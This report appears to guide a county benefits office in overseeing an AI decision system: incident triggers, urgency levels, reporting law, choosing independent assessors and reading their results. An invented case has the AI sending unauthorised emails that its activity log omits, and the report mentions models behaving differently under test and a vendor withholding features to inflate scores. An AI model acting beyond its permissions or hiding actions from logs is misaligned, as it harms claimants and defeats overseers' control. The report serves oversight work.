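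Good results can share a cause too. Kaur points out that if a model recognises tests and adopts one strategy for all of them, the combined results can't reveal more than that strategy does. Five clean tests of whether a system will break a rule may then provide little more evidence than one.

Adding triggers also adds false alarms, even if nobody combines the triggers. If ten independent triggers each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, a sound system has a 40% chance of setting off at least one. The director should decide how many false alarms the county can handle in a year and divide that number among the triggers, allowing more for those that detect the worst harm.

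### When the inputs are guesses

Nobody knows the true value of *p* or *L* for the county's system, and the cost rule is sensitive to both. The table shows how high *p* must be to justify a $40,000 assessment when *b* is 0.6.

| Loss if nobody finds the fault | *p* needed to justify a call |
|---|---|
| $200,000 | 33% |
| $500,000 | 13% |
| $2 million | 3.3% |
| $10 million | 0.7% |

Working out how likely a fault must be to justify calling is safer than arguing about the best estimate. With a loss of $2 million, calling after the alarm is right if the chance of a fault before the alarm was at least 0.43%, or one in 230. An adviser who thinks that chance was between 1% and 5% doesn't need to be more exact. With a loss of $500,000, the chance had to be at least 1.9%, which falls within the adviser's range, so the range doesn't settle whether to call. The director could then have the caseworker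 review another 100 claims before deciding, which takes 50 hours and costs far less than an assessment.

Guesses can also be biased. The office pays for the assessment, but claimants bear most of the loss, so an office that counts only its own costs will set *L* far too low. Even a good-faith estimate of $5,000 per error may not account for a claimant being evicted. Someone who did not choose the system should help set the numbers in advance, and the plan should record the range as well as the figure used.

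The rule does not work at all for very rare disasters. Suppose a fault could cause a loss of $1 trillion. If the chance of that loss is one in a million, the formula gives $600,000 and the county should call for an assessment, but if the chance is one in 100 million, it gives $6,000 and the county should not. No evidence that a county could collect would show which chance is right. Even for a harm that occurs once in 100,000 tests, Kaur calculates that a tester would need 299,572 clean results to keep the chance of wrongly passing the system below 5%. For dangers of this kind, the director should make the trigger an event, such as the system gaining access to something it was never supposed to reach, and call the first time it happens.

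## Grading urgency and deciding whether the system keeps running

An outside assessor may need days to start work and weeks to find a cause. Meanwhile, the county's system keeps recommending decisions on about 190 claims every working day. The director therefore needs written rules for how fast to act and whether to keep the system running while the cause is unknown.

### How software teams declare an incident

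Companies that run online services face the same problem. When an engineer declares an incident, one person takes charge of the response and starts a written record of it. Google's *Managing Incidents* gives three questions that one of the company's teams uses to decide when to declare:

- Does the team need a second team to fix the problem?
- Can customers see the fault?
- Is it still unsolved after an hour of concentrated analysis?

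A yes to any one of these questions is enough to declare an incident. Google prefers to declare early and close the incident after a simple fix, because organising a response is harder once a problem has been growing for hours. In the county, however, the second question would turn almost every wrong refusal into an incident. The office should therefore ask these questions only about events that the vendor's list of known failures doesn't cover.

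Google's *Incident Response* describes what happened when a team didn't declare an incident. On 22 May 2017, a developer noticed that Google Home speakers were fetching voice-recognition data every 30 minutes instead of once a day. He stopped the release of the new software, which had reached 25% of users. His colleagues blamed a known bug, raised the limit on requests and resumed the release, but that bug explained only some of the extra traffic. The new version reached every device on 3 June, and half of users' requests failed that weekend. Google concluded in its review that the team should have declared an incident early and held back the release until it knew the cause.

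Great Circle's *When to declare an incident* (2026) recommends that the person who notices a problem should only have to raise the alarm, and that an expert on call should decide how serious it is. The county has no such expert, so a duty manager has to grade incidents from written descriptions. Great Circle also warns against treating the incident count as something to reduce, because staff then stop declaring incidents.

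The duty manager also needs to know what to do if the director doesn't answer. The 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* from NIST, the US standards agency, suggests trying the same person again, waiting perhaps 15 minutes, and then going up one level at a time until someone responds.

### Scales of severity and recovery

Many companies grade incidents on a numbered scale, with 1 as the most severe. *Severity Levels*, by the incident-response software company PagerDuty, has five levels. The top level includes faults affecting many customers and security holes that expose customers' data, and the lowest covers cosmetic bugs. PagerDuty advises companies to make their own definitions specific, usually by stating the share of users affected. Splunk's *Incident Severity Levels 1-5 Explained* says there is no universal definition and that three levels are enough for some organisations.

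PagerDuty tells staff who are unsure between two levels to choose the higher one and review the choice afterwards. At a software company, choosing too high a level may mean a few engineers lose a night's sleep, but if the county's top level means switching off the system, the same mistake delays people's benefits. The director can still follow the rule, but should review any shutdown that results within one working day.

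NIST's 2012 guide, SP 800-61 Revision 2, grades incidents by their effect on services, their effect on information, and the effort needed to recover. The recovery categories are the most useful to an overseer because someone with no technical training can apply them by asking when the problem will be fixed. The county examples here are invented.

| NIST category | Meaning | County example |
|---|---|---|
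| Regular | Existing staff can recover in a predictable time | One letter gives the wrong appeal date |
| Supplemented | Recovery time is predictable with extra resources | 600 letters give the wrong date, and staff need overtime to replace them |
| Extended | Recovery time is unpredictable, and the organisation needs outside help | The system takes actions that its log omits, and nobody knows why |
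| Not recoverable | Recovery is impossible, so the organisation investigates | Claimants' medical records appear on a public website |

The vendor counts as outside help in NIST's sense, but it isn't independent. An "extended" incident that the vendor can't explain is a strong reason to call an assessor as well.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced that guide as Revision 3. It drops the table of recovery categories and keeps recoverability as one example of a factor to consider. It also leaves out most of the detailed instructions, because these now change too often for a single document. In 2012, organisations usually recovered within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. The old categories still work as a quick sorting method, though an overseer should expect more incidents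 to fall under "extended".

Revision 3 also distinguishes escalation (generally adding resources or time) from elevation (involving more senior managers). The county may need both, since a county executive can approve overtime but can't work out why a log entry is missing.

### Reporting deadlines in law

Several laws and codes set deadlines for AI companies to report incidents. A company that signs the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has between two and 15 days to send an initial report, barring exceptional circumstances. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* sets similar limits for providers of high-risk systems. The California statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives developers of frontier models 15 days. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe 72-hour limits in New York and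 Illinois.

| Rule | Limit for the first report | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm, including breaches of fundamental-rights law | The company learns that its model was involved |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious incidents | The provider learns of the incident |
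| California | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| Illinois | 72 hours | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |

If people are in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt, all three states shorten the limit to 24 hours and require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority. California's duties start on 1 January 2026, according to CalMatters (2025), and the New York and Illinois laws take effect a year later.

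Under the Code, a company has ten days to report a death but only two to report a disrupted power grid, so the deadlines don't depend only on how serious the harm is. One likely reason is that a disruption can spread while the company writes its report. The county can also grade urgency by how much more harm could happen before someone acts. If the system is sending claimants unauthorised emails every few minutes, the office should act within the hour, even if none of the emails has hurt anyone.

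Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one. The Code asks companies to record what they don't yet know, to update an unresolved report at least every four weeks, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system for regulators, which would be of little use if companies waited until they were sure of the cause.

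None of these deadlines applies to a county office that uses an AI system. Wrongly refusing someone benefits also wouldn't count as a critical safety incident in Illinois, where the term covers events such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of its model. Members of the public can send reports to the state in California and Illinois, but California only has to review those from developers. California also exempts developers' reports from its public records law, so the county might never hear about an incident involving the model it uses. The vendor's contract should therefore set a separate deadline, such as 72 hours, for reporting faults found by other customers.

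Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require European organisations that use a high-risk system to suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, and to tell the provider and the regulator without undue delay. If they identify a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the regulator. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 73, which covers the provider's own duty to report, is listed as starting earlier, in August 2026, so a provider should check with a lawyer when that duty begins.

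Article 26 states no exception for services people depend on, so a European benefits office would need legal advice before restricting a risky system instead of suspending it. The American county is free to weigh the two options.

### Stopping, restricting or continuing

Stopping the system protects claimants from its errors but makes them wait longer. Suppose about 190 new claims arrive each day and the county's caseworkers have a combined 64 hours a day to decide them. Each claim takes 20 minutes with a recommendation and 30 minutes without one, so the caseworkers can decide 192 claims a day with the system and 128 without it. Each day without the system therefore adds about 62 claims to the queue.

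Suppose also that each day of waiting costs a claimant an average of $20, for instance in late fees and interest. The system has the fault used earlier to set thresholds, which adds 32 serious errors a month at $5,000 each, or about $7,600 per working day. If caseworkers would not make these errors on their own, stopping the system for *T* working days prevents a loss of $7,600 × *T*. An average of 31 × *T* claims are waiting over those days, so the delay costs $20 × 31*T* × *T*, or $620 × *T*².

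| Length of stop | Loss prevented | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $7,600 | $620 |
| 5 days | $38,000 | $15,500 |
| 10 days | $76,000 | $62,000 |
| 20 days | $152,000 | $248,000 |

A short stop causes little loss, but after about 12 days the losses from waiting exceed those the stop prevents. The practical limit is shorter, because the claims that queued during the stop remain when the system restarts, and the office can clear only two of them a day without overtime.

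The figures in the table hold only if the fault is real. After an alarm from the running score on the monthly sample, the chance of a serious fault was only 14%. At that chance, stopping the system prevents an expected loss of about $1,070 a day, so a stop of two days or more costs more than it saves. The alarm is a good reason to call an assessor, but not to switch the system off for weeks.

Restricting the system often adds much less work than stopping it. In the earlier example, where the system wrongly refused claimants with a single legal name, the office received 60 claims from such people in six months. Deciding these without the system would take about 100 extra minutes of staff time a month. But a restriction works only if the office can tell which claims or functions the fault affects.

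The office can also return to an earlier version of the software, if the vendor still has it. Google calls such quick measures "generic mitigations" and warns that they are blunt and may cause other disruption, but the office can use them before anyone knows the cause. In one Google cloud service outage that lasted 6 hours and 40 minutes, engineers took more than three hours after the first alert to find a plausible cause. In its review, Google regretted that the team had no generic mitigation ready.

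Leaving the system running under human checks can still delay claims, because the checks take time. If the system recommends refusing 15% of claims, having a second caseworker decide each of those again would take about 14 hours a day. The queue would then grow by about 40 claims a day, nearly two-thirds as fast as with the system off. Checking a daily sample takes less time.

If the system is exposing private records or putting someone in physical danger, the office should stop it without first estimating the harm from the queue. The Council on Criminal Justice likewise tells agencies to stop operating a system immediately if a reassessment puts it in the prohibited category.

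### Saving the evidence before anyone repairs the system

A vendor may destroy evidence by fixing a fault, because an assessor may be unable to reproduce what happened once the faulty version has been replaced. Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authorities before altering a high-risk system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. The county's contract can similarly require the vendor to save a copy of the installed version and its settings before changing anything.

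NIST's 2012 guide recommends copying the state of a system as soon as anyone suspects an incident, before the people investigating it change something by accident. It also recommends logging who collected each piece of evidence, when, and where they stored it. The director can't copy a model that runs on the vendor's computers, but the county's IT staff can export the decision records, the mail server's records and the databases' access logs. If copying would take hours and the system is still doing harm, they should stop the system first.

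Some records must exist before the incident. The Code of Practice warns that relevant information may be scattered, lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of a serious incident, and requires signatories to keep incident documentation for at least five years. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short for the county, because an appeal can take longer to reveal an error.

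An investigator may want to leave a faulty system running to see what it does next. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between a thorough investigation and a quick return to normal work. The county can avoid most of this trade-off by testing a separate copy with made-up claims, which puts no claimant at risk.

### Three levels for the overseer

Three urgency levels are enough for the county, because the director has three choices about the system. The time limits are suggestions, and they start when the duty manager grades the incident.

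| | Level 1: stop | Level 2: restrict | Level 3: keep running with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Someone may come to serious harm within a day, or staff can't tell how far a serious fault extends | The office can separate the affected claims or function from the rest | A numerical trigger has fired, but nobody knows of serious harm still under way |
| Who must know, and by when | The director or deputy at once; the vendor and the county's lawyer within an hour; an assessor the same day | The director the same day; the vendor and an assessor within one working day | The director by the next working day; an assessor within five working days |
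| What to save | All logs, decision records, settings and permissions, plus the vendor's copy of the installed version | The same records for the affected claims or function, plus 50 unaffected claims for comparison | Records of the claims behind the trigger, with automatic deletion switched off |
| What happens to the system | Off, with a review every working day | On, without the affected claims or function | On, while a second caseworker decides a daily sample without seeing the recommendations |

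A misread payslip of the kind the vendor warned about stays outside the scheme.

The director may lower an urgency level only if records outside the vendor's control support the vendor's explanation and the county can enforce any restriction itself. The Google Home team resumed its release based on a plausible explanation that it hadn't confirmed, and a lay director is even more likely to accept such an explanation.

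### One day in the county office

In this invented case, a claimant receives an email on a Tuesday asking for bank statements, the earlier example of a forbidden action.

**9:10.** The claimant phones to ask whether the email is genuine. The caseworker didn't send it and tells the duty manager.

At 9:30 the IT department finds that the AI system's account sent the email, although the system's activity log shows nothing. The duty manager declares an incident and rings the director twice but gets no answer. At 9:45 the duty manager rings the deputy director, who takes charge.

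The email alone would be level 2, since the county can remove the system's access to email. But the deputy chooses level 1 because the log is incomplete and nobody knows what else the system has done.

**10:00.** IT staff have copied the mail server's records, the activity log and the access logs of the claims and payments databases. They disable the system's account. Caseworkers continue by hand, starting with claimants who have told the office they face eviction.

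By 10:30, the deputy has notified the vendor and the county's lawyer and has asked the vendor in writing to leave the installed version unchanged. The deputy then calls an assessor.

**12:00.** The mail server's records show 31 such emails since Friday. Six claimants have replied with bank statements, which went to a mailbox that nobody reads. Staff begin phoning all 31 people.

**1:30.** The vendor explains that an unannounced update on Friday switched on a feature that prompts claimants for missing documents. The vendor offers to remove the feature within the hour, but the deputy first asks for its separate log and for written confirmation that the vendor has saved the installed version.

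**3:00.** The vendor's log lists the same 31 emails as the mail server. If it had listed only 29, the system would have stayed off. Every entry in the databases' access logs also appears in the activity log. IT staff give the system read-only access to claims and block its account on the county's own mail server. A clerk starts rerunning the saved claims, because Friday's update may also have changed the recommendations.

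At 5:00, the saved claims show only the usual variation, so the deputy lowers the incident to level 2. The deputy then hands over command to the director, who has read the incident record, much as Google's engineers do. They say "You're now the incident commander, okay?" and stay on the call until the other person confirms.

Live use resumes at nine on Wednesday. The system was off for seven working hours, which added about 54 claims to the queue. The incident stays open because the assessor still has to find out whether the vendor's other features also keep their actions out of the main log.

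## Choosing an assessor and framing the question

The deputy director could call an assessor on the morning of the email incident only because the office had already chosen one. Checking a candidate's competence and independence can take weeks, so the director should do it before the system starts. The director should also sign a short agreement that sets the daily rate and how soon the assessor must begin.

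### Who could do the work

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, says third parties can confirm a developer's safety claims, bring independent methods and supply extra expertise. A county office nearly always needs the expertise but can sometimes do without the independence. A statistician in the county's health department can check the arithmetic if a rerun of the saved claims goes badly, but if the system has taken actions it didn't record, the county needs someone with no reason to protect the vendor or the office.

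| Assessor | Triggers that suit it | Can a county office get one today? | Cost and wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert elsewhere in the county | A number has crossed a threshold; two logs disagree | Yes, though the expert may answer to the same managers | Staff time; days |
| Sector regulator | A possible breach of law, such as leaked records or discrimination | The office can report a problem, but the regulator decides whether to act | Usually no fee; the regulator sets the timetable |
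| Government AI institute | Signs of a dangerous ability in the underlying model | The office can send information but can't commission work | No fee; perhaps no reply |
| Independent verification organisation (IVO) | A check against fixed requirements | Not yet under the new state schemes | Unknown |
| Specialist evaluator | Forbidden actions, false records, faults the vendor can't explain | Yes, more likely from a small firm than a famous one | By quote; probably weeks |
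| University group | Accuracy, unequal errors between groups, a check before launch | Sometimes, if the system fits the group's work | By quote; may depend on the academic year |

Government institutes are unlikely to assess a narrow local question, such as whether a benefits system applies one county's income rules. The UK's AISI has listed its testing priorities as misuse for chemical, biological and cyber attacks, effects on society, and systems that act autonomously. NIST started a voluntary testing programme for AI models in 2026, but its first three tasks concern image analysis.

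The state schemes for IVOs haven't started yet, and even a designated IVO may not be qualified for a particular assessment. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends designating IVOs for defined categories of work, so that an organisation qualified to assess AI tutors would not automatically be allowed to assess a company's cyber capabilities.

University groups can be just as specialised. UMass Chan Medical School's *Eligibility and Scope* limits its assessments to text-based tools for doctors' education that fit a scenario the school has already prepared. Virginia State University's *FRAME* is closer to what the county needs, because it is meant to give evidence to organisations that use AI but don't develop it. A nearby university with a statistics department and a social policy department may be the most realistic choice.

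Published prices for a job this small are scarce, so the director should get at least two written quotes. METR used $400,000 worth of model access on the Hugging Face intrusion, but that figure doesn't indicate what a county would pay. As a rough budget, two people each charging $1,000 a day, a rate invented for illustration, would cost $40,000 for 20 days. The wait is also hard to predict, but before a launch it is sensible to allow the one to three months that Canada suggests for a peer review. The county can't wait that long after an incident, which is another reason to sign the agreement early.

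Counties that use the same product could share the cost of an assessment. For example, ten counties could pay $4,000 each for a $40,000 assessment of the parts they have in common. Each county would still need some testing of its own rules and settings.

### Checking competence without being an expert

A lay director can check whether an assessor has the EU Code's three qualifications (expertise in the risk, testing experience and information security) by asking for evidence that is hard to fake.

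To check domain expertise, the director can ask each candidate how a benefits system is likely to go wrong. A candidate who talks only about jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) may be an excellent AI tester but know nothing about custody rules or single legal names. An AI tester and a benefits specialist can work together, but one organisation should be accountable for the whole report.

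To check a candidate's experience, the director can ask for an earlier report on a similar system, with confidential parts removed, and call the client. *Key Institutional Considerations* also suggests proficiency tests like those used in forensic laboratories, with the test cases hidden among routine ones if possible. The office can run a small version by giving each finalist the same 20 closed claims, five of which contain errors that an experienced caseworker has confirmed. A candidate who finds only two of the five needs a partner who knows benefits.

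Candidates can also say which testing standard they follow. NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, has published best practices for automated tests (2026). These don't cover how to interpret the results, so an assessor who follows them could still draw the wrong conclusion from a well-run test. They also don't cover how to run adversarial tests, in which someone deliberately tries to make the system misbehave.

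The director should ask where the assessor will keep claimants' records, who will be able to open them, when the assessor will delete them, and whether the assessor plans to paste them into another company's AI model. Having the assessor work on the county's own computers avoids most of these problems, and testing with made-up claims avoids nearly all of them.

### Checking independence

The obvious danger is that the company being assessed chooses and pays the assessor. *Key Institutional Considerations* compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. Investors relied on ratings that didn't reflect the risk.

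The paper proposes a compulsory fund that AI companies would pay into, with a separate administrator choosing and paying the evaluators. Its four authors all belong to an AI evaluation foundation, so they may have an interest in a larger market for such work, but the argument about incentives is sound. No such fund exists yet, but a county can get much of the same protection by choosing and paying the assessor itself. If the contract requires the vendor to cover the cost, it should fix the amount in advance and have the vendor pay the county regardless of the result.

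Five questions to the assessor cover most of the remaining conflicts:

- Do you or your immediate family own shares in the vendor or the developer? Anyone who does should stay off the team.
- Have you worked for either company recently, or do you hope to? Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in both directions between companies and auditors.
- Do you also sell repairs or advice to the companies you assess? An assessor who does may go easy on a future customer.
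- Does your fee depend on what you find? A bonus for a favourable result is plainly wrong, but so is a bonus for each fault, because it rewards exaggeration. Payment for completed stages of work avoids both.
- Who decides what the report says? It should be the assessor.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, sets similar minimum conditions, which Charnock and colleagues summarise. Evaluators must keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the outcome.

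The vendor still needs a chance to correct mistakes. UMass Chan Medical School lets an applicant check the facts in a draft, such as the system's version and settings, but the applicant can't change the criteria or control the clinical ratings. The county can give its vendor five working days to check a draft on the same terms.

Whoever designs the test has a subtler influence on the result. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* recommends asking who defines the harms, tasks and scoring, who controls the data and access, and whether the evaluator can publish, repeat and continue the work. If the vendor supplies the test claims, an honest assessor may report an excellent score on the claims the system handles best.

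The pool of qualified assessors is small, and few of them will have no ties to developers. Charnock and colleagues consider it impractical to ban everyone with past connections to leading developers. A job at the developer four years ago is tolerable if the candidate discloses it and a colleague without that history checks the conclusions. A candidate's failure to disclose such a job is a good reason to choose someone else.

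### Writing the request

The director can start by writing down the decision that the assessment will inform, and then the result that would change it. France's AI evaluation institute, INESIA, similarly advises evaluators with limited resources to begin with the decision that the result will serve, according to a summary by AISI. "Is the system safe?" is a poor question, because an assessor could work on it for a year and no answer would help the director decide what to do.

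*Key Institutional Considerations* describes a plan that the evaluator records before testing begins. The plan covers the question, the system version, the intended use, the people affected, the methods, and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. The evaluator documents and explains any later changes. This stops an assessor from quietly replacing a hard question with an easier one. It also lets the county compare bids, since each candidate can respond to the same request with a plan and a price.

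This draft continues the invented email incident. The system is running again without access to email, and the county doesn't know whether other features' actions are also missing from the main log.

| Part of the request | The county's wording |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to restore the system's email account, and which features to leave switched on |
| Question | Can any feature take an action that the main activity log doesn't record? |
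| Version | The version installed on Friday, with the model version and settings that the vendor saved on Tuesday |
| Evaluation boundary | New income-based claims at this office, and every feature that can send a message or change a record. The accuracy of recommendations is outside the boundary |
| People affected | Claimants who may receive messages, and caseworkers who rely on the log |
| Evidence needed | The vendor's full list of features, all its logs, the county's mail and database logs, a test copy with made-up claims, and an interview with the engineer who built the email feature |
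| Method | The assessor proposes one and records it before testing |
| Time | 20 working days, with interim findings after five |
| Result that would change the decision | A feature that leaves out even one action goes off. A feature that the assessor can't test also goes off. Email returns only if the email feature passes |
| Report | To the director and the county auditor on the same day. The vendor may correct facts but not conclusions |
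| Urgent findings | The assessor telephones the director at once if claimants are in danger, and the county executive if the director doesn't act |

The director should avoid adding questions. An accuracy test would need different evidence and perhaps a different expert, and it would take time away from the question that keeps the incident open. The office can commission that test separately.

Sending the report to the county auditor as well prevents a director who hoped for a mild report from hiding a harsh one.

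### How access and time affect the finding

With access only to the outputs, the county's assessor could show that a feature leaves actions out of the log, but probably not why. The assessor could find the cause in the vendor's code and settings, and might learn from the engineer that the same team built three other features the same way. *Key Institutional Considerations* separates upstream information, which the developer holds about how it built and tested the model, from downstream information about the system in use. The county already has much of the downstream information, such as its complaints and mail logs, and should hand it over on the first day.

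More access isn't always useful. In the county's case, the suspected fault is in the vendor's logging software, and the model's weights would not show it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argues that API tests alone can't identify some large-scale risks, and that evaluators need a model's weights and the infrastructure it runs on. That is a good argument for a regulator investigating whether a model could help build a weapon, but it hardly applies to the county's question. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is worth remembering when an assessor lists everything the vendor gave it access to but says little about what it tested.

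Time matters most for faults that appear only occasionally. Suppose the system has 12 features that can act on their own, and testing one feature once takes ten minutes. The arithmetic used earlier for a clean sample of claims also gives the chance of catching at least one omission. The table assumes eight-hour days.

| Testing time | Tests of each feature | Chance of catching a feature that omits 1 action in 10 | Chance of catching one that omits 1 in 100 |
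|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 12 | 72% | 11% |
| 10 days | 40 | 99% | 33% |
| 75 days | 300 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

The EU Code suggests a minimum of 20 business days. If preparation, interviews and writing take half of that, ten days remain for testing, which is enough to catch a frequent omission but not a rare one. In a three-day visit, assessors would miss even the frequent omission more than a quarter of the time.

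Better access can make up for less time. An assessor who can read the logging code might need only an afternoon to find an omission that would take months of testing to catch. The director should ask candidates what access would shorten the work and pass their answers to the vendor.

A fixed end date makes the cost predictable, but the assessor may run out of time just after finding something odd. Charnock and colleagues describe a flexible alternative in which the work continues until it meets agreed criteria, with an optional maximum length. For the county, that could mean 20 days, plus up to five more if the assessor explains in writing what still needs testing.

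### Assurance levels

Two assessors can reach the same conclusion on very different grounds. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit of a leading developer can support.

The paper describes level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a starting point for all leading AI developers. At the lower levels, an auditor can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company. Since levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, no auditor publishing a report today can honestly rule out material deception by the company.

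A level describes the strength of the evidence, so a developer can fail a level 2 audit and pass a level 1 audit. The levels weren't written for a county's vendor, but the director can still ask, for each conclusion in a report, whether the assessor verified it directly or relied on the vendor's word. The claim that a system has 12 features is much better supported if the assessor counted them in the installed software than if the number came from the vendor's list.

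### Whether an embedded evaluator can be independent

Evaluators embedded at a developer can have the deepest access, but only because the developer invited them. That matters to a director who wants to rely on their reports about the model in the county's system.

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators with employee-like access can examine that information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic says these evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Apollo Research says that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

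Other industries also station inspectors on site. Charnock and colleagues point out that the US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and that federal inspectors must be present when a plant slaughters animals for meat. These examples support having inspectors on site, but they are weak evidence that evaluators at an AI company will be independent, because the nuclear and meat inspectors work for the government and have legal authority to be there, while an AI developer hosts its evaluators voluntarily.

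*Key Institutional Considerations* argues that when evaluations depend on a company's consent, the company controls the terms. It also cites Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff. People who share friends and a view of which risks matter may overlook the same things, even if no money changes hands. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the science of evaluation and the field's independence.

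The sharpest dispute is over what outside evaluators can publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over this to protect trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Two days after that report, Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of credible partners but finds that their access falls short of the employee-level access chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

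Even an unpaid assessor can be influenced by its relations with developers. METR's need for good relations with AI companies affected the drafting of its unpaid Hugging Face report. Whether the developer can end access at will or block a report is a better guide to an assessor's independence than whether it is paid. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers have only a narrow right to remove sensitive details, and that evaluators state whether a removal affects their conclusions. They also describe a looser option, an exit clause that would let the developer suppress the findings and disclose only that a review took place.

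Critical findings from embedded evaluators are strong evidence, since the host would usually have preferred not to see them published. Favourable findings deserve less weight until the director knows the publication terms. If a developer can use an exit clause, the absence of bad reports is very weak evidence about its models.

### Reading the answer

Suppose the county's assessor finishes after 20 days, having run 40 tests on each feature it could reach.

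| Result | Features | What the director does |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 9 | Leaves them on, for this version only |
| Failed | 1, the calendar feature, which left 1 of its 40 actions out of the log | Switches it off until it passes a retest |
| Could not be assessed | 2, which the vendor would not activate in the test copy | Switches them off and asks the vendor again |

The vendor withheld two of its 12 features from testing, which raised its score from 75% to 90%. It could then truthfully announce that nine of the ten tested features passed. *Key Institutional Considerations* treats "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding that the report must state, so that a company can't earn a pass by refusing access.

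A "passed" result also needs a number beside it. After 40 tests with no omissions, the director can be 95% confident only that a feature omits fewer than about 7% of its actions. That rate may be acceptable for a feature that drafts notes, but not for one that changes bank details. The director can leave such a feature off or pay for more tests.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends stating which contexts the results apply to, since some tests imitate an ordinary user and others a malicious one. If the county's assessor used only ordinary claims, the nine passes don't show how the system would handle a claimant who hides instructions in a scanned letter.

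The report should also separate planned tests from discoveries along the way. While testing the calendar feature, the assessor might notice that three refusals cited the wrong income limit. Because the assessor found them by chance, they can't give an error rate, but they do justify a planned test, which the office can begin with its own saved claims.

The county must weigh these findings and make the decision itself. A feature with a small, known fault may still be worth using if caseworkers can check it. The director should record any decision to accept a fault, including the reason and who made it.

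### When to retest and when to close

For each failure, the assessor should describe the problem and the evidence that would show the vendor has fixed it. A quick repair is encouraging but proves little. Anthropic fixed one monitoring fault less than 24 hours after METR identified it, but someone still had to check that the repair worked.

Repeating the original test may not be enough to confirm a repair. The calendar feature omitted one action in 40, or 2.5%. If the vendor changed nothing, another 40 tests would still come out clean 36% of the time (0.975^40). Bringing that chance below 5% takes about 120 clean tests, or 20 hours of work. Repairs to frequent faults are easier to confirm, because a feature that had omitted 8 of 40 actions would almost never pass 40 more tests without a repair. The assessor should also rerun a few tests on the other features, because a repair to shared logging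 software can break something that used to work.

A finding should also state the conditions under which it expires. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption behind them no longer holds. The county can use its written triggers for changes and the yearly return visit as those conditions. *Key Institutional Considerations* notes that leading developers average about two months between model releases. At $40,000 per full assessment, a county that accepted every release and had each one assessed could spend $240,000 a year. It can spend much less by keeping one fixed version for longer and asking the assessor to retest only what an update could have affected.

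The director can close the email incident when every failed feature has passed its retest or is permanently off, and every untested feature is off or a named person has accepted its risk in writing. The two features that the vendor wouldn't activate stay on the record as untested, so that nobody switches them on next year thinking the assessor approved them.

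## How calling criteria fail in practice

The county now has written triggers and an assessor under contract, but someone still has to notice a trigger and call the assessor. There appears to be no published study of whether written criteria make people who oversee AI systems call for help in time. Charnock and colleagues recommend event-based reviews of AI developers. They support the idea with reasoning and the example of the Hugging Face investigation, but they don't compare organisations with and without triggers.

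The closest evidence comes from hospitals. Many have an emergency team, usually including intensive care staff, that ward nurses and doctors can call when a patient shows predefined signs of getting worse. Like the county director, a nurse must decide whether to bring in someone more expert before knowing what is wrong.

### The MERIT trial

*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports the first randomised trial of such teams, MERIT, which took place in 23 Australian hospitals. Twelve hospitals introduced a team and spent four months teaching staff when to call it, while the other 11 carried on as before. The criteria included a pulse below 40 or above 140, a breathing rate below 5 or above 36 a minute, and serious worry about a patient for any reason. Staff carried the list on their ID badges. In the six months after the training, the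 researchers counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care.

Staff in the 12 hospitals called an emergency team 8.7 times per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of bad outcomes was 5.31 per 1,000 compared with 5.86, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.64). Among patients who met the badge's criteria for a call and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%.

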